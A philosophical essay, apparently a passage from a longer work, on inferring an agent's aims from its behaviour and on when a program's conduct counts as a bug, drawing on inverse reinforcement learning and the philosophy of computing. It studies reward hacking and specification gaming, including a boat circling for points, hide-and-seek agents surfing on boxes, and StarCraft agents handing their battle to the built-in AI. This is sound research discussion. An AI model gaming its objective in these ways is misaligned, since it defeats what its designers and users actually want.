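The same collection includes a case in which aim and skill are hard to separate even in a person. Markus Zijlstra is an expert at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war. He watched the program Diplodocus play Germany with fleets instead of the usual armies, an opening that did very well but left it open to attack. He suspects that experienced players could raise their average results by copying it, but he still won't play the full opening because he hates throwing away a game he would otherwise do well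 in. His refusal is a mistake if he wants the best average but not if he wants steady results, and his moves are the same either way.

### Revealed preference, charity and the intentional stance

One response is to consider only the choices, not any mental states behind them. Samuelson's proposal to infer preferences from purchases grew into the theory of revealed preference. Some economists go further and hold that a preference is nothing but a pattern in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism and defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons.

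For a behaviourist, a boat that always circles when it could race prefers circling, and it is irrational only if its choices are inconsistent. A behaviourist cannot say that the boat wants to finish the race but keeps failing, because on this view only its choices could make that true.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought we could see someone as mistaken only if we saw her as mostly rational. His teacher W. V. Quine had imagined a translator who must work out an unknown language only from the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct. Davidson asked how anyone manages to interpret anyone else, since we can't tell what a speaker believes until we know what her words mean, or what they mean until we know what she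 believes. His answer was the principle of charity: we begin by assuming that she is mostly coherent and mostly right. Lander University (2005) quotes his description of other people as "more or less rational creatures mentally inhabiting a world much like our own".

On this view, we can call one of a person's choices irrational because the rest of her behaviour makes sense. If nothing she did made sense, we would have no grounds for attributing any particular aim to her, and so no aim that she could be failing to serve. A charitable observer of the boat would look for an aim that its laps serve, and scoring points is the obvious candidate. But an observer who always finds a sensible aim will never find a mistake, so charity needs a limit. We can't work out where to set that limit from the boat's behaviour.

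Daniel Dennett's version is more practical. To adopt the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing a chess program can expect it to take an undefended queen without knowing its code. According to *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, Dennett's test is whether this approach predicts the behaviour successfully and efficiently. It doesn't matter for this test whether the program "really" has desires.

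When such predictions fail, the observer can instead predict from how the thing was designed, which Dennett calls the design stance. Calling a program irrational then roughly means that treating it as rational no longer predicts what it does. "It wants points" predicts the boat's course well and "it wants to finish the race" predicts it badly, so Dennett's test favours the first description, under which the boat is acting rationally.

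An observer of animals can start from a short list of likely drives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) mentions feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. There is no such list for a language model, so both its goals and its beliefs are uncertain. The same is true of the program steering the boat.

### Several boats on one course

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observations would not be enough to tell odd aims from irrationality. They imagine an observer who knows the agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. This observer can predict the agent perfectly but still doesn't know its aims.

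They split the policy π into two parts. The reward R says how good each action is for the agent in each situation. The planner *p* is a function that takes in a reward and produces a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, habits and biases. A pair fits the observations if

*p*(R) = π

Any reward fits the observed policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

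Let S be the boat's score, and suppose as before that a lap earns 10 points and nobody interrupts, so that circling is worth more than racing. Then all three of these pairs fit:

- maximise(S) = circle
- minimise(−S) = circle
- habit(0) = circle

The second holds because any plan that maximises S also minimises −S. It describes a boat for which every point is a loss and which always picks the worst plan available. In the third, no outcome is better than any other, and the planner makes the boat circle regardless of the reward it is given. A human spectator might add a fourth, in which the boat wants to finish but cannot resist a target.

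| What the boat values | How it plans | Verdict on its circling |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Picks the best plan | Rational |
| Avoiding points | Picks the worst plan | Wrong at every turn |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Neither rational nor irrational |
| Finishing the race | Chases any target nearby | Distracted |

Someone who wanted to help would add targets for the first boat and remove them for the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper decides, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that the observations cannot exclude.

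### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation in this sense does not favour sensible explanations over contrived ones.

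1. Take the shortest program that describes any pair that fits. Add a brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward, and the program now produces the policy.
2. Add another brief instruction, "always return this policy, and value nothing", and the program describes the habit pair. So the habit pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair there is.
3. Take any pair that fits and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The two signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same, so every pair has an opposite of nearly the same length.

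Suppose that "maximise the score" takes 5,000 bits to write out for the boat, including the rules for scoring. The habit pair can reuse that description and add "do whatever a score maximiser would do, and want nothing", for a total of perhaps 5,100 bits. The description of the boat that hates points might take 5,020. These lengths are invented, but the differences between them would be small in any ordinary programming language.

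Even a small difference in length could matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But the lengths depend on the programming language, and one with a built-in command for minimising losses might reverse the order. We can't tell from the boat's behaviour which language to use. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat two explanations as equally simple when their lengths differ by less than some modest constant, and admit that in a peculiar enough language the reasonable explanation would be the shortest.

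They also argue that a reasonable account of a human being would be much longer than these contrived ones. When people have just looked at the last digits of their social security number, those digits affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of such effects. It would also have to classify some choices as mistakes, and people disagree about which ones are, as they do about Allais's gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about length as a conjecture supported by argument, not as a theorem.

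The player meant to win the boat race but spent ten minutes chasing targets. To explain this as distraction, we have to specify how close a target must be to tempt her and how long the temptation lasts. The explanation that she wants points is simpler and fits the same ten minutes. If we always chose the simpler explanation, we would mistake her lapse for a preference.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting the time a program takes to run still leaves contrived pairs near the top. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the habit pair, but other contrived pairs would still pass because they divide the complexity more evenly.

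### Adding assumptions

People often judge one another irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that drivers who miss a turning seldom wanted to miss it. Revealed preference assumes the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail.

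Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who try to work out a reward from behaviour, often assume that the agent is "noisily rational". It usually picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close in value. In the standard version, the odds between two options are

P(circle) / P(race) = exp(β × [value of circling − value of racing])

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. Suppose a boat circles in 80 percent of its runs. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value is about 1.39. The boat could be precise and care slightly, or be careless and care a great deal. If β may be negative, it could also be a boat that prefers racing and tends to choose the worse option. Observers dismiss that last possibility because they assume that β is positive, and no number of further runs would have told them so.

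Given such an assumption, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its preferences than one that never does. A perfect maximiser shows which option it prefers but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that noisy comparisons between sequences of events can identify a reward more precisely than noiseless ones, because the error rate shows how much better one option is than the other. This works only if the observer knows exactly what kind of noise to expect. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that noisy rationality is a poor model of people, since a perfectly noisy-rational agent would have to estimate every value correctly before making its errors.

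The assumptions can also determine in advance whether a behaviour counts as a mistake. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers an agent's goal from its movement, assuming that the agent takes roughly the shortest path to a goal on a fixed list. Given the circling boat's movements, such a program could infer that the targets were the boat's goal, if they were on the list. It would have no good way to infer that the boat was trying to finish but doing so badly. The paper acknowledges that strongly irrational movement would break the link between intention and behaviour.

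### Moving the targets

An observer can change the lagoon and see what the boat does, rather than assume more. Suppose that finishing still earns 100 points and that the boat knows about each change.

| Change | Boat that wants points | Boat that wants to hit targets | Boat that steers by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the targets to another bay | Follows them if the trip pays | Follows them | Circles the empty lagoon |
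| Keep the targets but award no points for them | Races to the finish | Keeps hitting them | Keeps circling |
| Award the same points for passing buoys instead | Goes to the buoys | Keeps hitting the targets | Keeps circling |

An observer of the original game could not tell whether the boat was maximising points or target hits, because hitting a target always earned points. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. The available routes limit what an observer can learn about a reward, because the agent can show only the differences those routes allow. If two features always rise and fall together, even unlimited observation will not reveal which one the agent is pursuing.

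The test depends on the boat knowing about the change. A trained network that sees only the water and the targets can't tell that the points are gone, so it would keep circling even if points were its only aim. The observer could train it under the new rules until it responds to the change. But training alters the network, so the boat that finally heads for the finish may no longer have the aim the test was meant to reveal.

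We need to check an agent's ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well an agent does at a task with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. An agent that is bad at measuring may build a poor tower of blocks and still be trying its hardest. We could test the boat by putting it on a track with no targets. If it finishes there in 50 steps, its failure to finish in the ordinary game isn't due to poor steering. It might still want to finish but get distracted.

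Armstrong and Mindermann's argument limits what any such experiment can show, because their observer already knows the boat's full policy, including what it would do after every change. A boat that behaves like a points-seeker in every test could be seeking points, but it could also be trying to avoid them and always picking the worst plan, or following a sufficiently elaborate set of habits. The tests do rule out a simple habit, such as steering in the same circle whatever happens. We can also learn a great deal from them if we assume that the boat is at least fairly good at achieving its aims, but the tests cannot establish that assumption.

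### How much remains hidden from a good observer

Even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans, the agent's behaviour only narrows the range of possible rewards. In the boat race, if the boat plans perfectly, discounts by 1 percent a step and values finishing at 100, the observer can infer from its circling that a lap is worth more than about 6.4, but not whether it is worth 7 or 700.

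An observer can narrow this down by threatening to interrupt. By the earlier calculation, a boat that circles when nobody interferes but races when each lap carries a 10 percent risk of interruption must value a lap at between 6.4 and 13.8. If it switches at a risk of 5 percent, the value is about 9.9. But this estimate depends on knowing how patient the boat is. If the true discount factor were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the same switch would imply a value of only about 6.

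Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions can't be detected even with unlimited data. Some of these differences don't matter, such as doubling every reward or adding a potential-based shaping reward. The researchers stress that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in the intended use.

A reward inferred from behaviour can become unreliable when the environment changes. Suppose a target always falls over when the boat hits it. The boat's behaviour then gives no evidence of how it values a target that stays upright, so the inferred reward can give that outcome any value and might be badly wrong in a new version of the game with sturdier targets. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on where a move leads, an inferred reward may be almost unconstrained where the new environment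 works differently from the old one.

Watching the agent in several environments helps resolve the ambiguity. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work shows that as few as two can be enough if they differ in the right ways. But this result relies on the standard assumption about noise. It shows how to find an agent's reward when we know how the agent plans, so it doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which is about agents whose way of planning is unknown.

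### Measuring whether there is an aim

A more modest question is whether the agent is pursuing any goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how much better an observer predicts an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random.

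In their example, a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese to the left or the right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. One that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The scores add up over a series of choices. A boat that turned towards a target every time in ten such choices would score 6.9, which corresponds to odds of 1,024 to 1 against it having chosen at random.

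A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. A negative score would show that the mouse avoids cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or likes it and chooses disastrously.

The result also depends on which goals the observer tests. Any agent that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the emptiness objection applies here too. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by testing goals that concern the agent's surroundings rather than its own actions. In one experiment, on a small grid with a cliff, they enlarged the goal area from one square to four. An agent that planned perfectly for the true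 reward then scored lower for pursuing it, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. A search over other possible goals still gave high scores, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. Similarly, the CoastRunners boat might appear to want its three targets in particular, when any others worth as much would have suited it equally well.

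### Hidden aims and missing aims

An observer might be unable to tell odd aims from irrationality because the boat has a definite aim that its behaviour doesn't reveal, or because there is no fact about what its aim is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions both possibilities in a single footnote. The difference matters because someone who calls the boat irrational could be wrong about its aim only if there is a fact about what that aim is.

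Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, come close to the second view. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. In a maze with no cheese, every path is as good as any other, so an observer can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. The boat's goal could likewise be to score points, to hit targets, or to score points before the time runs out.

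These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but weaker reasons to think that no fact exists. A mouse in an empty maze might still be hungry, and we could find out by adding cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence of absence.

Looking inside an agent can sometimes reveal its aim when its behaviour fits more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that she will. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her head and found that it estimates her chances from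 the cards and calls when they are good, that would support the first explanation.

Similarly, a boat program that calculates the score of each plan and picks the highest differs from one that looks up its moves in a table, but if they steer identically, no amount of watching would reveal the difference. Hassabis used evidence from inside the program when he reported AlphaGo's estimates at moves 79 and 87, though he added that by what the program "thought" he meant only the output of one of its networks.

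Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a reading works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the program for the boat that hates points stores the score with a minus sign and picks the plan with the lowest total. We could say that the boat hates points and always chooses the plan it likes least, or that it wants points and chooses the plan it likes best. Programmers often write maximisation as minimising a loss, and nobody concludes that their programs are acting against their own wishes. Unless something else in the program marks high or low numbers as good for the boat, it is hard to see what fact could make one description right and the other wrong.

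## A bug as a departure from the designer's intention

The same boat program can count as seeking points or as avoiding them, depending on how we read a minus sign, and the program itself may not settle which reading is right. Many people similarly think of a bug as a gap between what a system does and what its makers meant it to do. On this view, nobody can identify a bug by studying the system alone. Petricek (2015) states in *Miscomputation in Software Development* that the notion of malfunction in programs relies on a specification outside the code.

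*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) describes a programmer who wants to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it prints 7. Nothing in the computer has broken, and the same code would be correct in a program for adding. Her program has a bug only because she wanted 12. The bug is still there when the program is given 2 and 2 and prints 4, the answer she wanted.

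One objection is that intentions are private and vague. A defender can reply that the designer can write her intentions down as a specification, a statement of what the system should do, and other people can then check the system against it.

### What makes a statement a specification

Turner's *Computational Intention* (2020) uses the greatest common divisor to explain what a specification is. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 48 and 18 it is 6. This definition becomes a specification only when somebody decides that a program must conform to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's earlier phrase for a specification's role, "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

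Suppose a program prints 3 for 48 and 18. If its author meant it to find the greatest common divisor, she has to fix the program. But if a stranger found the program, ran it a few times and guessed that it finds the greatest common divisor, he should give up his guess when he sees the 3 and leave the program alone. Both see the same output contradict the same definition, but only the author treats that definition as a specification. The stranger was using it as a theory of what the program does.

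ChildOfCv's account of the Q\*bert timer is a theory in Turner's sense, because he would have to revise it if the cartridge turned out to behave differently. In that case, Hampton might have wanted to change the cartridge instead.

*Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing methods that tolerate errors, defines a program as correct if, for each input, it produces only outputs that developers and users have decided are acceptable. For the multiplying program, 12 is acceptable for 3 and 4, and 7 is not. A physical fault causes an error only if it leads to an unacceptable output. If a thermostat must turn on the heating below 18 degrees and a bad memory cell changes a reading of 12 to 13, the heating still comes on, so the system has masked the fault.

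### Errors at different levels

In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished a machine that fails to carry out its instructions from one that carries them out perfectly but reaches the wrong result. Philosophers of computing have since drawn finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six levels of description for a computing system: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below it. For example, if the intention is for a phone to block nuisance calls, the specification might require it to keep a regularly updated list of call centres' numbers and reject any call from them.

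In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) used such levels to classify errors. The table follows the summaries of their classification in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) and in the encyclopedia. The call blocker examples are invented.

| Error | What goes wrong | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Somebody misunderstands the task or asks for incompatible things | Any level from the intention to the program | The customer wants to block all unknown callers but never miss a new client |
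| Failure | One level does not meet the requirements of the level above | Design, algorithm or program | The algorithm overlooks numbers with a foreign prefix |
| Slip | The programmer breaks the rules of the programming language | Program | A bracket is missing |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down | Execution | The phone overheats during a call |

Game players and engineers use "bug" for errors in several of these rows. If ChildOfCv is right about the blinking pyramid, the fault was in Hampton's program, which overwrote its own timer while the console worked correctly. In CoastRunners, the hardware didn't malfunction and the scoring worked as written, but the researchers had misjudged what a high score would show, so the mistake was in the specification.

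Floridi and colleagues go further and argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction at all. They distinguish *dysfunction*, in which an artefact does its job less well than it should, from *misfunction*, in which it does its job but has an unwanted side effect. A car's starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions, and a camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand misfunctions. We find either fault in a motor or camera by comparing it with normal ones of the same type. But every copy of the program that adds instead of multiplying behaves the same way, so there is no good copy to compare a bad one with. If one copy does behave differently, they blame the hardware it runs on.

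Floridi and colleagues apply this to a 2008 update for the online game EVE Online. The update used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file Windows needs to start, and left several thousand computers unable to start. Every copy of the update behaved the same way, so Floridi and colleagues trace the problem to the design.

According to Floridi and colleagues, a whole type of software can misfunction by producing a side effect, but only by comparison with a possible program that does the same job without it. The side effect must also be avoidable. We don't call a petrol car's pollution a malfunction, since petrol engines can't run without polluting. They expect that we may begin to do so once clean cars are widely available at a similar price.

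Both sides of the dispute over Q\*bert can be right. The cartridge runs Hampton's program as he wrote it, so the uncounted death is just how the cartridge works. Calling it a bug can also be right as a claim about the design, since a very similar game could have counted the death. The two sides disagree only if one of them also makes a claim about what Hampton or Parker Brothers wanted.

### Kripke's adding machine

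The philosopher Saul Kripke gave an argument that we can't identify a bug without referring to the designer's intention. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains it using an invented operation called quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

Suppose we type 68 + 57 into a machine and it prints 125. This output fits both an adding machine that is working properly and a quadding machine that has malfunctioned, since a quadding machine should print 5. If the machine prints 5 instead, the output fits both a broken adding machine and a working quadding machine.

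Feser, following Jeff Buechner, argues that we can't settle the matter by asking what the machine would have printed if it had not malfunctioned, because we have to know which outputs are malfunctions before we can answer. Inspecting the wiring doesn't help either, because wiring that produces 125 is good wiring for an adding machine and faulty wiring for a quadding machine. Kripke remarked in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a designer might even want to use slipping gears or melting wires, so that what one person calls a breakdown is perfect operation to another.

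We can invent a Q\*bert analogue of quaddition and call it Q\*bert-prime. In the ordinary game, every fall from the pyramid costs a life. In Q\*bert-prime, every fall costs a life except a leap with Coily close behind. We can describe the Atari cartridge as a faulty version of the ordinary game or a flawless version of Q\*bert-prime. Both descriptions fit every byte on the cartridge and every point the network scores.

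An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a real circuit can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a device has two inputs and outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the device computes AND. If a low voltage stands for "true", it outputs "true" whenever at least one input is true, so it computes OR. We can't say that one of its outputs is wrong until somebody tells us how to read the voltages.

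Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of how a machine computes a function needs only a minor addition to escape Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. If he is right, we can discover that a machine computes addition without asking its designer. But this would not be enough to identify bugs. We know that the faulty multiplying program computes addition, and to call that a bug we also have to know that it should have multiplied.

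*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* uses the example of telephones to argue that bugs are no less real for depending on what people want. Telephones exist, even though something is a telephone partly because people intended it for a certain purpose. Their malfunctions are just as real, though there would be none if nobody had ever intended anything.

### Hacking takes two rewards

Computer scientists have reached a similar result by a different route. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 conference paper, Skalse, Howe and colleagues give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Their definition needs two reward functions. One is the proxy, which the agent receives in training, and the other is the true reward, which stands for what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π. The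 two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A change of policy can improve the proxy and make the true result worse. The earlier boat race example gave 10 points for a lap and 100 for finishing, with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the designer cares only about finishing and gives it a value of 1.

| Policy | Points (proxy) | Finishing (true reward) |
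|---|---|---|
| Race | 60.5 | 0.605 |
| Circle | 94.6 | 0 |

The proxy ranks circling above racing and the true reward ranks racing above circling, so the pair is hackable. If the designer had wanted points all along, the true reward would be the same as the proxy, and no change of policy could raise one while lowering the other. The boat would then not be hacking anything, even though it would follow the same course and earn the same 94.6 points.

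The boat trains only on the points, so the true reward doesn't affect what it learns. An agent that wants points can therefore choose perfectly and still hack its designer's reward, because we judge its choices by the table's points column but judge hacking by the true reward column.

The definition is also symmetric, so a hackable pair of reward functions stays hackable when the two are swapped. If engineers trained a boat to finish the race, but their client wanted points, the boat that raced to the finish would be the one failing the client. Skalse and colleagues admit that the symmetry is counter-intuitive. It means the definition can show that two rankings conflict, but not which one should take precedence. Somebody has to choose which reward function is the true one, just as somebody has to take Turner's definition as a specification.

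A designer can leave things out of a reward without making it hackable, though mistakes are easy to make. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| Value to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Reward to the robot | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
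| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

The reward in the second row ignores the kitchen but does no harm, because cleaning one room never earns more than cleaning two. The pair of rewards becomes hackable, however, if the robot may act at random. Suppose it compares cleaning the attic on half of all days with cleaning the kitchen every day. The attic plan earns more on average, 0.5 a day against 0, but gives the owner less, 0.5 against 1.

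Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in their sense. They call this definition conservative because it requires only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. A designer who complains of an actual hack has to show that the agent made such a change.

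### Surfing on boxes

The hide-and-seek game is a harder test of the view than the boat race, because the agents learned several tricks that nobody had taught them and the researchers welcomed only some. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps. The researchers, Bowen Baker and colleagues, had hoped for inventions like these, but they also saw three that they did not want.

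In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever, and the seekers never found them. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. In a later version, the hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which made the ramps pass through the wall. The seekers learned to surf on boxes.

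Someone who didn't know the researchers' aims would probably call only the ramp a bug, because solid objects don't pass through walls. An endless plain is not an error in physics, and the rule that let agents push themselves in mid-air worked as coded. The intention view explains why all three were unwelcome. The researchers wanted strategies that people might try in a real game of hide-and-seek, and people can't run away forever or surf across a floor on a box.

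But the explanation relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. Nobody had told the seekers to climb ramps or to surf on boxes. If the researchers had been studying how agents adapt to strange physics, they might have welcomed the surfing as well.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

A fault in the environment is even harder to find when the environment is a real room. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Dharna and colleagues describe how the search connected transistors through a grid of switches. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles a second, and a steady rhythm. Bird and Layzell had deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit.

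One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers looked at its output on an oscilloscope, they saw that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The search had built a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Each test lasted only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was steady for that long.

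The computers gave off radio waves and the circuit amplified them, as the laws of physics require. Unlike a simulator, the laboratory had no code that could contain an error. If there was a bug, it was in the score, which rewarded amplified noise and sampled it too briefly. But the score was faulty only because Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator. An engineer who wanted a detector for stray radio waves might have been satisfied with the same circuit and score.

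Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, but they also wanted to learn whether artificial evolution would exploit physical properties that engineers leave out of their models. They had removed the capacitors to force an unusual solution. The radio answered their research question even though it failed as an oscillator, so on the intention view, whether it counts as a bug depends on which intention we mean.

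### Handing over the battle

The agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge found a way to win without fighting. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without shaping rewards, the scores rose and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in program took over their units and fought quite well.

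The researchers changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues therefore list the case as a flaw in the environment. They add that if the researchers had instead penalised agents for letting the program take over, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. Similarly, they say the case of the hiders who ran away for ever could have gone in either category, because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward.

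The flaw existed before anybody changed a line of code, because the researchers wanted agents that could command an army and had agents that walked away from one. The later repair can decide only what kind of flaw it was. A designer can fix this by changing either the reward or the environment. On the intention view, something should change, but the designer may choose what to change on other grounds, such as cost.

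### More than one designer

Each case so far has involved a single design team. Suppose Ann and Ben design a boat race together. Ann wants players to race to the finish line, while Ben wants them to collect points and sees finishing as one way to score. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the boat that circles hacks Ann's reward but not Ben's. Ann and Ben can each say clearly whether the circling is a bug, but there is no answer for the pair unless they have agreed on whose wishes count.

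Companies usually do agree on something. Turner says developers begin with a rough theory of what their clients want and revise it after interviews and focus groups. At some point they stop revising it and treat it as a specification. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, Turner says the theory has "hardened into a rule". If Ann and Ben have signed a document that makes the race the aim, the circling is a bug even though Ben is happy with it. If they have signed nothing, the first error is their own, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts inconsistent requirements as a mistake at the level of intention.

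When a company adapts a game for a new machine, as Parker Brothers did with Q\*bert, the original may serve as the specification. Suppose the original accidentally lets players walk through a wall. If the company promised a faithful copy, a version that keeps this behaviour is correct and one that removes it has a bug. If the company promised only a good game, the behaviour is probably a bug in the new version too.

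Researchers who train an agent on someone else's game have their own intentions, which can differ from those of the game's designers. StarCraft's built-in program fought competently, as its makers intended, so only the researchers who had built a training environment around the game had reason to complain.

People may also agree that something has gone wrong but disagree about whose design was at fault. Floridi and colleagues attribute the EVE Online trouble to whoever designed the update. Buda and colleagues report that a later analysis blames the engineers of Windows, who could have prevented the deletion of such an important file.

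### Things that nobody thought about

Most intentions don't cover every case. Floridi and colleagues observe that we can't define a camera's function as taking pictures without burning anyone, making distracting noises, giving off smoke and so on, because the list would never end. They treat such demands as constraints on how a camera does its job, but nobody can list all the constraints either.

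Krakovna and colleagues describe the real problem behind simulator bugs as a failure of abstraction. The designer works with a simplified picture of the world, and the agent finds something missing from it. For example, someone who builds a system to improve traffic flow might assume, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no security holes.

Even the main purpose of some software is hard to state precisely. In *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a philosophical dialogue about errors in programs, a speaker proposes that the specification of Google Translate must have been to translate well and accurately, and is told that this is "more of a marketing slogan than a specification". The dialogue also discusses the Y2K bug, which arose because many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. One speaker classes it as a mistake, since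 nobody had expected the software to be running in 2000. For decades the programs had done what their programmers wanted, and they became faulty partly because people kept using them.

When the designer has not considered a case, we might ask what she would have said about it. This works well for EVE Online. Probably nobody had written down that an update must not stop customers' computers from starting, but we know what the developers would have said. It works less well for surprises that turn out to be valuable. If someone had described move 37 to AlphaGo's designers before the match, they might have taken it for an error, as expert players did when they saw it. We could ask instead what the designers would say once they understood the move's effects, but then we would be asking whether they would come to approve of the move rather than whether they intended it.

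Buda and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a use that the specification doesn't foresee is an error only if the specification explicitly forbids it. They compare two events from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi began to make digital paintings with the drawing tools in the spreadsheet program Excel, and Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which stole passwords and sent itself to everyone in a victim's address book. Neither use was in the original specification. Excel's developers later promoted Horiuchi's technique and released better drawing tools, while software makers responded to the virus by blocking downloaded macros (small programs that automate tasks) unless the user allows them.

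This rule has the advantage that we don't have to guess what a designer would have said. It fits the box surfing quite well, because the researchers had to decide whether they minded it. But it implies that the EVE Online update contained no error until somebody explicitly ruled out disabling customers' computers, which is hard to believe. It seems better to say that the designer's known purposes settle the clear cases, and that in the others there may be no bug until somebody decides.

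### Environments that nobody wrote

Some agents now train in environments that no programmer wrote line by line. The imaginary version of Doom in which fireballs vanished was a neural network that had learned to predict the game from recordings. Dharna and colleagues say that the blind spots of such a model effectively become new laws of physics for the agent. Nobody had decided that fireballs should vanish or written a rule against it.

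Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no proper functional specification of its own, because its function emerges from the training data. They recommend judging it together with the data and the training program that produced it. This provides a standard for judging the imaginary Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber chose recordings of the real game because they wanted a model that behaved like it. Fireballs don't vanish in the real game, so the model departs from what they wanted, even though no faulty line of code caused the difference. If they had trained it to invent new games, they might have welcomed the vanishing fireballs.

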